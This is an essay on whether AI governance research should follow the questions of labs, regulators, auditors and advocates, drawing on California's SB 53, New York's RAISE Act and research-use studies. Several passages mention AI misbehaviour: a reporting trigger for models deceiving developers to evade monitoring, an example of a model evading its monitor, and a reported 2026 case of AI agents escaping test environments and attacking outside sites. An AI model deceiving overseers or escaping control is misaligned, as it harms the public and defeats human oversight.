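# Should AI governance research follow the needs of labs, regulators and auditors?

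## Who produces AI governance research, and who applies it?

AI governance research is the study of how people and institutions make decisions about artificial intelligence, and of which laws, institutions and company practices would improve those decisions. A researcher might ask how a company should judge whether a new model is safe enough to release, what a government inspector needs to know about that judgement, or how rival states could agree to limits that neither would accept alone. The practitioners who apply the answers work in the companies that develop advanced AI (the "labs"), in regulators, in audit and evaluation bodies, and in advocacy groups. People disagree about how far practitioners should set the researchers' questions, and the disagreement is harder to resolve because the two groups overlap so much.

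### How the field grew

In *AI Governance*, an early overview of the field, Allan Dafoe (2018), then at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, sorted its questions into three clusters: what the technology can do and how fast it is moving, the politics among firms, governments and publics, and the institutions people would ideally create to manage the transition. He distinguished AI safety researchers, who work on the technical side of building AI, from governance researchers, who work on the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) gave "governance" two definitions. Descriptively, it means the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies and laws. Normatively, it means a good set of such processes, which usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive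 ones. A practitioner with a decision to make will tend to want normative research, though it is hard to recommend a process well without first describing the one in place.

Dafoe made an early case for the field in 2018, arguing that leaders of governments and firms were already asking for guidance while scholarly attention remained "negligible". He wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who put extreme stakes first, and he said he concentrated on extreme risks over moderate ones for that reason. Many of these readers were in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. In the acknowledgements he thanked Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the lab Anthropic, and Jade Leung, who by late 2025 was the British Prime Minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, a government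 body that tests advanced models.

By 2023 there was enough AI governance research to need a taxonomy. In his literature review *Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas divided it into research that clarifies the problems, research that identifies options for dealing with them, and work that argues for specific policies. He also complained that the field's programmes were still unclear to both insiders and outsiders.

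Dafoe's old centre is now an independent organisation called GovAI. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its director, Ben Garfinkel, gives the mission as helping decision-makers through the transition to a world with advanced AI. GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff and spent $11.9 million that year, almost double its 2024 spending. Applications for its three-month fellowships rose from 9,700 to 18,000. Its researchers answered a growing number of requests for advice from AI companies writing their safety and security policies and from government bodies writing public policy. About 60% of former fellows hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after leaving, and recent destinations include Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

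Independent institutes such as the Institute for Law and AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also produce AI governance research. University groups sometimes write directly for governments. For example, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* for California's governor. Labs employ policy staff who take part in the same research community. Nitarshan Rajkumar co-wrote a GovAI paper on infrastructure for AI agents in January 2025, and that November he sat on a GovAI panel as a member of Anthropic's international policy team. "Researcher" and "practitioner" are therefore best understood as roles, and one person may hold both within a year.

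### What practitioners decide

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025, is a useful guide to the decisions facing a lab. It requires large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish a framework covering ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards to apply, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the response to serious incidents. Lab staff have to settle all of these whether or not research exists to guide them.

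Regulators decide what to require, what to look at and when to punish. In California, the Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, which arrive through a portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's key definitions each year, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. New York's RAISE Act goes further by creating an office within the Department of Financial Services with power to write rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) allows that office to consider additional reporting requirements, for example on what a lab learned after an incident. An official with that power needs to know which extra information would be worth collecting.

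Audit and evaluation bodies test a lab's models or check its claims, and have to decide how much evidence is enough. SB 53 requires large labs to disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators, but does not require them to involve any. California has since moved towards giving outside evaluators and auditors a larger role. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the recently signed SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, also recently signed, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

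Advocacy groups decide which rules to press for and how strict those rules should be. A bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists three such groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the source of SB 53. A group drafting a bill may be the first to need a workable definition, yet advocacy groups are easy to overlook when the field is divided into labs and the state.

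### What it means to use research

Carol Weiss, who spent years working with the US government on the uses of social research, thought it was rare for a practitioner to read a study and then act on it. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, her 1979 article, summarised on AcaWiki, describes seven ways of understanding research use, three of which matter most here.

The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), a review by a committee of American social scientists, describes four ways officials use research. In instrumental use, a study supplies information an official needs to make a decision. In conceptual use, research changes how the official sees a problem, so that different options can seem worth considering years later. In tactical use, an official who has already made a choice uses research to argue for it. In imposed use, a law obliges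 an agency to follow the evidence.

Weiss explained that the instrumental kind is rare because several conditions must hold at once. Someone with the authority to decide must face a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information. The research must fit the circumstances, reach a clear result, arrive in time, be understandable to the person deciding and not run against strong political interests. As a rough measure of this rarity, the National Research Council reported that programmes backed by evidence made up under 0.2% of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011. There are exceptions, such as census counts, which are translated almost automatically into seats in Congress.

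Recent events in California come unusually close to meeting Weiss's conditions. In September 2026 the governor, Gavin Newsom, gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the AI safety laws, including outside evaluators and an emergency shutdown for dangerous models. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that he had vetoed a bill with similar measures, SB 1047, two years earlier. The politics changed after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments, attacked outside websites and companies, and alarmed the public. Similar measures had already been proposed, which fits Weiss's view that research mostly influences policy by percolating slowly until circumstances favor its use.

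Real cases are harder to sort by kind of use. SB 53's opening findings praise the principles of the working group that wrote the California Report, which has a chapter on adverse event reporting. Legislators may have learned something from the report about why reporting matters. They may also have wanted respected academic names behind a bill whose predecessor the governor had vetoed. The findings don't show whether either is true. The National Research Council accepts that the boundaries between kinds of use blur, and doubts that users themselves could say which kind they were making. It also sees some value in partisan use, since opponents find evidence-based claims harder to ignore and have to answer them.

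Researchers who believe that research matters only when it settles a decision will take their questions from pending decisions, which practitioners know best. Research that changes how people see a problem need not fit the goals of anyone now in office, though Weiss warned that bad generalisations percolate as easily as good ones. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe makes a related contrast between a product model, which values research for its answers, and a field-building model, which values the expertise and networks it creates.

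### Questions, money and publication

People who argue about whether research is "independent" often conflate who chooses the research question, who provides funding or access to models, data or staff, and who controls whether and in what form the results appear. Research can be independent in one of these respects but not in another.

GovAI's fellows carry out a research project of their own choice, while its risk management team expects much of its 2026 work to concern how companies can comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU. The funders it names for 2025 are philanthropic: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Requests for advice came from companies and governments, so knowing who funds GovAI would tell you little about who seeks its advice.

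One hypothetical professor chooses a question alone, finds that only a lab's internal logs can answer it, and gets the logs on condition that the lab approves the paper before publication. Another takes a question from a regulator and accepts public money to study it, under a contract that guarantees the right to publish any result. The second professor's work is more practitioner-oriented, but I think it is also more independent. Capture, in which a regulator or research field comes to serve those it oversees or studies, can happen through the choice of question, data access, funding or control over publication, so a researcher who guards only the choice of question can still be captured through the others.

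### One reporting rule, four questions

Incident reporting shows how research questions depend on who is asking. Under SB 53, a developer of a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule for emergencies.

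The definition of a critical safety incident has four branches:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The act reserves the term for risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
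4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Labs urgently need to know when the reporting period for an incident starts. California's SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, but it does not define "discover", and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to settle the meaning for themselves. If an engineer sees an odd log entry on Monday, a safety team confirms on Thursday that the model evaded its monitor, and the lawyers conclude a week later that the event qualifies, any of those days might count as the discovery. New York's text narrows the choice, because its 72 hours run either from a determination that an incident has occurred or from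 the moment the developer learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. A lab would still want research on which warning signs justify such a belief, and on how to get them from an engineer to a lawyer in three days.

A regulator cares more about whether the definition covers the right events. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that most triggers in SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require confirmed harm.

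The difficulty, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, is that a lab may watch its model help someone towards a chemical or biological weapon but never see the harm, which happens elsewhere. Of SB 53's reporting triggers, only the one for deception applies without confirmed harm. The paper proposes requiring reports before harm occurs when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the risk and its result. (It quotes the stolen-weights trigger as including property damage, but that wording comes from SB 53's whistleblower provisions. In the definition that governs reports to the state, the trigger covers only death and bodily injury.) The test-environment escapes of 2026 made this a current issue for California, and Newsom's September order asked for ways to extend reporting to "a range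 of loss-of-control incidents".

Auditors, by contrast, need to tell whether a lab has reported everything it should. Checking an existing report is fairly simple, but to check that none is missing, an auditor must know what the lab's monitoring would have detected, how long the lab keeps its logs, and who had the authority to decide that an event didn't meet the definition of a reportable incident. SB 53 helps because it requires large labs to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and makes them liable if they break their own frameworks. What counts as adequate evidence that nothing happened is a research question, and auditors have a reason to ask it that labs and regulators don't quite share.

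Scholars without a client can also ask why the law takes the form it does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that New York adopted California's definition after dropping an earlier one with thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and that neither state defines the word "incident" itself. Most policy definitions, including those of the OECD and the EU, count only harm that has occurred, while broader ones include events that could have caused it. A scholar might study who gained from the narrower choice, or whether a duty to report makes labs look less hard for things they would have to report. Practitioners are unlikely to commission the second study, and labs have some reason not to want it done.

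Researchers who are free to choose their own questions do not necessarily have the information to answer them. Incident reports are exempt from public-records law in both California and New York, so outsiders will have to rely on anonymised, aggregated summaries. California must produce these each year from 2027 and New York from 2028, and both states must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets.

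## Why take research questions from the people who will apply the answers?

Outside researchers often lack information that practitioners have. Labs hold the incident logs, regulators know what their inspectors can check, and legislative staff know which amendments a committee would accept. A researcher who starts from these people's questions is more likely to reach an answer they can use. Supporters of practitioner-oriented research add that research has no effect if nobody reads it, and that some laws already require methods nobody has worked out.

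### Getting read and getting used

Jason Green-Lowe, then head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, estimated how much attention a policy idea can expect there. In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts, he imagined a congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for each. If the staffer divides those hours among 20 topics, one of them AI, and then divides AI's share among 25 proposals, each proposal gets an hour a year, or perhaps half that after interruptions. These numbers are guesses, but even if they are wrong by a factor of ten, the staffer would have little more than a working day for each proposal, and would be unlikely to spend it on a long paper that never mentions a bill.

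Experiments suggest that presenting research to officials can change policy. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, invited a random selection of Brazilian mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on trials of reminder letters to taxpayers. The invited group covered 881 municipalities and the comparison group 937. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the comparison municipalities were sending such letters, and attending the session had raised that figure by 10 percentage points. According to *Measuring the impact of information on mayors' policy decisions*, a summary from the poverty research centre J-PAL, the invitation alone raised it by only 4 points, since 38% of the invited mayors came. In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see the results of a study of early childhood programmes,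 though about a quarter of officials did not change their beliefs after learning a result.

Hjort and colleagues accept that the session may have worked by drawing attention to tax compliance, or that a recommendation alone might have worked as well. Reminder letters are cheap, and no powerful group opposes them. AI companies do oppose some of the rules that governance researchers propose, and Green-Lowe counted 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, though many of them presumably worked on other issues. The Brazilian result is therefore better evidence that ignorance can delay an easy policy than that a briefing can get a contested policy adopted.

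Officials can also know about a finding and not use it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed 73 trials that 30 US cities ran with a "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to official messages. Although the cities had taken part in the trials, they adopted only 27% of the tested messages. The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict adoption, and the best predictor was whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent. Kim told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that cities kept about 10% of new letters, while adoption was more than 50 percentage points higher when the change was made to an existing letter. The pattern also held for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it more to inertia than to cost.

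A city official could have told the researchers which letters went out every year. Such knowledge is the best argument for involving practitioners early, because it can shape the form of an answer as much as the question. But when DellaVigna and colleagues asked experts and practitioners to predict the results, both groups overestimated how far evidence would drive adoption. It may therefore be more useful to learn what practitioners already do each month than to ask which findings they would welcome. In AI governance, a researcher with a better way to classify incidents might build it into the reports that labs already have to file under SB 53, instead of proposing a new document.

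New laws create routines of this kind, along with deadlines. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, urgently calls for better methods of risk modelling, even though its author wants to move effort out of research. The reason given is that European officials were due to start enforcing the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers on 2 August 2026. An official without a method has to accept the company's own or leave the requirement unenforced. If researchers wait until a topic interests them, the company's method may already be the standard by the time they start work on it.

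### Usefulness and depth

Many scholars would object that questions set by users produce shallow work. In the United States this view owes much to Vannevar Bush, who led the government's scientific effort in the Second World War and then wrote *Science: The Endless Frontier* (1945), a report on funding science in peacetime. Bush held that scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends, and that applied work drives out pure work when the two mix. He also promised that basic research, left alone, would eventually lead to new technology. Donald Stokes's *Completing the Bush Model* explains that these ideas appealed to scientists because they wanted to keep the government's wartime funding while reducing its control over what they studied. Congress did not adopt Bush's plan for a largely self-governing agency, so scientists relied on his theory to protect their independence.

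Stokes, a professor of politics at Princeton, argued in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) that research can pursue both use and understanding. He replaced the single line from basic to applied research with two separate questions: whether the researcher wants to understand something fundamental, and whether the researcher has a use in mind. Niels Bohr, working out the structure of the atom, wanted only to understand. Thomas Edison wanted only a commercial electric light. Louis Pasteur wanted both, and he founded microbiology by studying spoiled milk and wine, anthrax in sheep and rabies in people. His work would belong at both ends of the old line. Stokes called this kind of work use-inspired basic research.

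Stokes gives an example closer to research inside a lab. Irving Langmuir became interested in the surfaces of General Electric's electronic components, which were so new that no scientist had seen them before. He won a Nobel Prize for working out their physics, and the same work led to patents that secured the company's market position for years. Large AI models are also new, and a researcher who never deals with the people running them may not know which features need explaining.

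People who cite Stokes tend to skip the limits of his argument. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, complains that education researchers treat Pasteur's square of the diagram as the place where everyone should work, sometimes adding arrows that point towards it. Stokes drew no such arrows. He thought pure research could lead to applied research or the reverse, with or without Pasteur's kind of research in between, and he did not want funders to favour one kind. His argument therefore answers the objection that useful questions must be shallow, but it gives no reason to stop asking questions that aren't aimed at use.

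Researchers can also have a use in mind without letting the user word the question. An auditor looking for unreported incidents might ask only for a checklist, when the problem calls for a general account of what auditors can conclude from an absence of reports. A researcher who just supplies the checklist may miss the general finding, as Edison did. Stokes recounts that Edison noticed a strange effect in a heated filament, wrote it in his notebook and went back to work. If he had considered what it meant, he might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron.

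### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe thought better questions would not be enough, and that many researchers should change jobs. He compared researchers to surveyors on a construction site. A crew of 1,000 gains a lot from one surveyor, because everyone works faster on a well-planned site, but a crew of two should not make one of them a surveyor. In his view, AI governance research mostly helps by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are.

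He ranked work by its distance from the goal of changing AI developers' incentives. Officials who make and enforce rules are at level 0. Advocates, who try to persuade them, are at level 1, and people drafting model laws for advocates to promote are at level 2. Commentary on someone else's proposal is at level 3, and general theorising is at level 4. He put a 73-page RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction at level 4 because its most common recommendation was further research. He advised people who stay in research to move at least a level closer to the goal, and to spend 5% of the time each paper took, or one working day for a four-week paper, getting it to someone with authority.

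Green-Lowe counted researchers and advocates at US organisations, mainly from their websites and partly from LinkedIn. He classed people by job title, treating a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" as an advocate, and divided managers and support staff in proportion to their organisation's work. He left out government employees, technical AI safety researchers, most professors and anyone who seemed to oppose regulating AI companies. He found 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 to one. He was confident that the true ratio, by his method, lay between three and four.

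Outsiders cannot check the classification. Green-Lowe did not publish the list, because some of the organisations prefer to keep a low profile, and offered it only to people who wrote to him with a specific concern. He describes some of his decisions as snap judgements. He also had a stake in the answer, since his series opened with an appeal for donations to CAIP, which most of the large AI safety funders had turned down. But several of his choices worked against his conclusion, such as not counting British researchers whose work bears on US policy or the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Leaving out his own ten staff favoured his conclusion, but counting them all as advocates lowers the ratio of researchers to advocates only to 3.1. When he allowed for researchers who do some advocacy on the side, he got about 180 to 65, still nearly three to one.

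The omission of government staff seems more serious than any of this. Green-Lowe excluded officials because they are not supposed to advocate for particular policies, which is reasonable in a count of advocates, but officials use research too. When he wrote, he could also find almost no US law that required anything of AI developers. California and New York have since passed such laws, and people in both states have to apply them. His figure of 3.6 is probably a fair estimate of researchers per advocate but a poor one of researchers per practitioner.

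### Political will

In a post, the head of CeSIA argues more broadly that the main obstacle is that powerful people do not believe there is a serious problem. The author estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. Companies get more of their time. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The author thinks the field should have between one and three advocates for each researcher. The author also wants funders to stop treating repetition as waste because, although novelty matters most in research, policymakers tend to be persuaded by hearing the same thing from several independent people.

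The author acknowledges a stake in this, since CeSIA does the kind of work the post recommends. The post takes its figure of 3.6 researchers per advocate from Green-Lowe, so the two sources are not independent evidence for it. The post reported that only one of 1,534 written submissions to a UN consultation on AI contained the word "takeover", but a reader who used a language model to classify them by meaning found that 108 (7%) raised loss of control or something similar. The author then narrowed the claim, saying that under 1% discussed extinction or human disempowerment.

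This argument rests on the claim that people already know enough to act. SaferAI, an organisation that rates how labs manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic, and calculated that a company adopting every good practice found at any lab would reach 59%. The gap between 35% and 59% supports the claim, because labs could close it without new research. The remaining 41 points are harder to interpret, because they may include both known practices that no lab follows and things that nobody yet knows how to do.

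Several readers suggested that an alarming incident would eventually create the political will. The author doubted it, arguing that officials respond to an event only if someone has prepared them to recognise it. Governor Newsom's September order is a partial counterexample, since the test-environment escapes did prompt it. But the order gave agencies only about two months, too little time to start and finish serious research, so they had to rely on work done before any official asked for it. This counts against both moving researchers into advocacy and having them wait for requests.

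The post does not ask for research to stop. Its author would still fund studies of open questions, such as whether digital minds can be conscious, and lists other work that would help directly:

- Studies of which arguments move a government adviser from worrying about cyberattacks to worrying about loss of control.
- Methods for turning political will into specific requirements, including the risk models for European enforcement.
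- Demonstrations that current models can be dangerously misaligned, one of which the author uses in every presentation to policymakers.
- Research that might show the whole strategy to be mistaken.

Most of these questions come from practitioners, who may not like the answers. In a comment on the post, a professional advocate described a Social Change Lab trial with about 3,500 participants that compared how different AI harms affected people's willingness to act. Extinction had the least effect. Reading about AI-enabled warfare made participants more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did. The head of CeSIA urges advocates to name extinction openly, so someone in that job might not want this finding but ought to have it.

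### A model of the staffing argument

Green-Lowe wrote that the value of the field's work is something like the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. A small model can illustrate this idea, but all its numbers except his two head counts are invented.

Let A be the number of advocates and R the number of researchers, with a fixed total of 258. Let p(R) be the chance that an advocate's work succeeds, given the research available. The value produced is then

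V = A·p(R)

Suppose that nothing succeeds without research, so p(0) = 0, and that p is concave, meaning each extra researcher raises the chance of success by no more than the one before. The best split follows in three steps.

1. Moving one person from advocacy to research loses p(R) and gains A·p′(R), where p′(R) is the amount by which one more researcher raises the chance of success. At the best split these are equal, so A = p(R)/p′(R).
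2. Since p starts at zero and each researcher adds no more than the last, the average contribution per researcher, p(R)/R, is at least as large as the contribution of the next one, p′(R). It follows that p(R)/p′(R) is at least R.
3. Therefore A is at least R.

So under these assumptions, the best split never has more researchers than advocates, whatever the shape of p. For example, if p = R/(R+50), 50 researchers give each advocate an even chance. The condition in step 1 becomes A = R(R+50)/50. Substituting A = 258 − R gives R² + 100R − 12,900 = 0, so the best split is about 74 researchers and 184 advocates. V is then about 110, compared with 45 for the split Green-Lowe counted.

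The obvious reply is that research does more than help advocates. Researchers train future officials, advise labs and notice problems early. Suppose each researcher adds a fixed amount b in these ways, so that

V = A·p(R) + bR

Now the best split requires p(R) = A·p′(R) + b, where b is the value of a researcher's other contributions. At Green-Lowe's count, p(R) is 0.802 and A·p′(R) is 0.044, so b has to be 0.758. The observed split is therefore best only if a researcher's other contributions are worth about 95% of what one more advocate would add. Replacing the invented 50 with another number does not help much, because the figure cannot fall below 1 − A/R, which is 72%, for any concave p that starts at zero.

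People who favour the present balance can accept the algebra but reject one of its assumptions. Anyone who accepts Dafoe's field-building model may find 95% believable. Green-Lowe agrees that research brings credibility and contacts but thinks they are worth less than another person talking to politicians.

The number of people who can use the research also matters. If officials, lab staff and auditors, whom Green-Lowe did not count as advocates, use the same research equally well, the observed split is best when there are about 970 of them. This follows Green-Lowe's own reasoning about surveyors, and it favours practitioner-oriented research, because a paper that only advocates can use has 56 potential users, while one that labs and regulators can also use may have hundreds.

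The assumption of concavity is another weak point. Research may be of little use until there is a good deal of it, as when a safety test needs a theory, a measurement and a threshold before an inspector can apply it. If p grows with the square of R, the best split is two researchers for each advocate. Green-Lowe would shift the split toward advocates, since he thinks the founding research is finished and a stock of neglected policy ideas already exists. If past papers contribute as much as 92 current researchers and never go out of date, the best number of new researchers in the model is zero. How quickly governance research goes out of date is therefore one of the main disagreements between the two sides, and neither has measured it.

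Critics of advocacy reject the more basic assumption that more of it always helps. The CeSIA post responds to Dean Ball, a policy writer who thinks early regulation may lock in the wrong approach. If he is right, some advocates do harm, and research that helps them see this is worth more than the model allows. The model also assumes that a good researcher would make an equally good advocate, although Green-Lowe himself says the two jobs suit different people.

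The same model can compare changing what researchers study with changing how many there are. Suppose only one researcher in ten now produces anything an advocate can use, which is close to Green-Lowe's complaint about abstract work. With the staff he counted, V is about 16. Moving people into advocacy until the split is the best possible, without changing the research, raises V to about 27. Redirecting all the researchers to usable questions, with nobody changing jobs, raises it from 16 to 45.

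## What is lost when research answers only the questions practitioners already ask?

The estimate that favoured redirecting researchers counted a paper as useful only if an advocate could use it immediately. But some research becomes useful years later, and some shows that practitioners have been working on the wrong problem. A field that took every question from labs, regulators, auditors and advocates would probably do less research of both kinds. How much that matters depends on how well practitioners can foresee what they will need, and on whether researchers choosing their own questions would do any better.

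### Preparing for decisions that nobody faces yet

In his 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe tried to explain how governance research has an effect. He starts from the end of the process, when a chief executive, a general or a diplomat makes an important decision. Research helps by supplying assets for that decision, such as technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility that gets those advisers a hearing. Dafoe calls this a two-stage asset-decision model, in which researchers build up assets now and decision-makers draw on them later.

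Dafoe's product model and field-building model differ over what research funders should pay for. On the product model, a funder is buying an answer. Dafoe's example is COVID-19 vaccine research, where everyone could see in advance what the product would be and why people would want it. He thinks researchers help sustain this view, because a grant application does better with a concrete story about what the work will deliver. On the field-building model, most of the value comes from how the work develops the field. Researchers become more competent, newcomers get training and jobs, and people with thoughtful views gain authority.

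Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from something other than the answers it produces. For technical AI safety research, he thought the answers counted for more, but still less than half. He offered no data for either estimate, and he was running a centre that trained researchers, which gave him as much reason to favour field-building as grant applicants have to favour products. GovAI's record of placing its fellows in governance jobs is evidence that this other value exists, but the placement rate doesn't show how much of the total it makes up.

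Even if Dafoe's figure is right, it doesn't tell us whether practitioners should set the questions. Suppose that following their questions raises the value of the answers by a fraction g and lowers the value of everything else by a fraction l. The total changes from 1 to

0.2(1 + g) + 0.8(1 − l)

which is an improvement only if g is more than four times l. So if practitioner-oriented research doubles the value of the answers, it is still worth doing as long as the other assets lose less than a quarter of their value. And they may not lose any. Dafoe's assets include connections and influence with policymakers, and a researcher who spends a year helping a state agency to design an incident form will probably acquire more of both than one who spends it on theory. (This matters for the staffing argument too, which turned on how much researchers contribute apart from their papers.)

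The more likely loss is breadth. If every researcher studies whatever is before a legislature this year, they will all know the same few subjects. Dafoe's main example concerns a subject that no official could have requested. In 1913, when nobody knew how to build an atomic bomb, H. G. Wells imagined such weapons and sketched what they might do to international politics. Dafoe credits Wells with helping the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that the world would need some form of global control to avoid an arms race.

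When governments tried to agree on nuclear control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details that nobody could have worked out 30 years earlier. American and Soviet leaders were also bargaining over Eastern Europe, the United Nations was new, and companies had an interest in nuclear energy. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical ability of people such as Robert Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal at the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly, in Dafoe's view. Groves had also encouraged American officials to believe that their monopoly on the bomb would last a long time, and they had few other people to ask because he controlled the information about the weapons and about the world's nuclear supplies.

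Dafoe concludes that a plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead will almost certainly fail, but that people who have tried to write one will be better prepared when the time comes. The nuclear negotiations are one example, and they failed even though brilliant experts took part. The point about Groves seems stronger. Officials who rely on a single informed insider cannot tell when the insider is wrong, and today's labs are in a similar position regarding what their unreleased models can do.

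Dafoe thinks most researchers should still aim at good research products, since this is how they gain competence and credibility. He compares this to government support for basic science, where officials award grants on the merits of the research but justify the spending by its by-products, such as trained people and new businesses.

In a note to the essay, Dafoe adds that the product model fits better as a problem becomes urgent and someone needs a written solution, with drafting the constitution of a new institution as the extreme case. By this reasoning, the share he put at 80% has probably fallen for incident reporting and third-party audits, where California and New York now have laws to apply. It may not have changed much for international control, which he considered one of the most important problems in the field.

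### Problems without a client

Dafoe's model concerns answers that will be useful later. Liu and Maas (2021), in *Solving for X?*, go further and doubt that the problems are ready to be solved. They observe that most AI governance strategies address clear, separate and pre-defined problems. They think such work may be necessary but insufficient, because many of the problems AI creates are "wicked". The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced this term in 1973 for social problems with unclear boundaries and conflicting requirements, in which dealing with one part tends to cause trouble in another. Whoever first defines a problem with unclear boundaries will leave something out, and a researcher who accepts that definition will leave it out too.

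Liu and Maas therefore want researchers to do problem-finding as well, and they distinguish four levels of governance research. Problem-solvers work on the lower two and problem-finders on the upper two. Applied to incident reporting, the levels might look like this:

- Level 0, business as usual. A researcher asks whether existing duties, such as the laws on reporting data breaches, already cover what happened at the lab.
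- Level 1, governance puzzle-solving. The existing law does not fit, so the researcher works out a new definition of an incident, or the point at which a lab has "discovered" one.
- Level 2, disruptor-finding. The researcher looks for ways in which AI could upset governance itself. If AI agents write a lab's logs and draft its incident reports, a regulator may no longer learn much from either.
- Level 3, charting macrostrategic trajectories. The researcher asks where policy as a whole is heading, for example whether reporting rules lead to stronger controls or relieve legislators of the pressure to adopt any.

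A lab's lawyer or a state official will ask the questions at levels 0 and 1 without prompting. An official might well be interested in the question about AI-written logs after hearing it, but nobody has the job of coming up with it.

Some problems also lack a client partly because no one is clearly responsible for them. Dafoe's essay separates misuse and accidents, where some person could have prevented the harm, from structural risks, where it is hard to find such a person. He uses the example of the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, the fast armoured warfare of the Second World War and climate change. No single engineer or official could have stepped in just before the harm and stopped it. AI might cause similar harm by reducing workers' share of income, or by improving sensors until a nuclear first strike looks tempting. A labour ministry would see part of the first problem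 and a defence ministry part of the second, and each might regard most of its problem as someone else's responsibility. This makes it less surprising that US state committees leave some risks out of their reports on AI.

Many scholars prefer to work on defined problems. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* argues for choosing discrete problems, such as autonomous weapons in armed conflict, and designing an international regime for each, using strategies that have worked for earlier technologies. One advantage is that people can tell whether a regime has worked, while it would be much harder to tell whether someone had successfully charted a macrostrategic trajectory.

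The idea of a wicked problem is also weaker than its popularity suggests. *The wicked, wicked problems* argues that several of Rittel and Webber's criteria are so vague that on a broad reading every social problem is wicked, and on a narrow one almost none are. Rittel and Webber also contrasted wicked problems with a misleading picture of science, in which problems arrive well defined and the possible solutions can be listed. Liu and Maas's argument doesn't need the term, only the claim that some problems appear before any practitioner is responsible for them, or fall between the responsibilities of two practitioners, a claim we can check case by case. Maas's later review, *Advanced AI Governance*, begins with work of this sort, including research on what forms advanced AI might take and when it might arrive.

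### Good and bad reasons for not asking

Practitioners often have a good reason for not asking a question. They may know that an agency lacks the power to act on any answer, that insiders settled the matter years ago, or that no obtainable evidence would decide it. A researcher who doesn't know this could waste a year on the question.

But people in organisations also ignore questions because they are busy. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) draws on organisational theory to argue that people in institutions respond to uncertainty by looking for solutions close to the ones they have, reusing their routines and dealing with whatever has their attention. The US cities that mostly kept to their old letters behaved this way. A routine can help research get adopted, but the people who run it have difficulty noticing what it misses.

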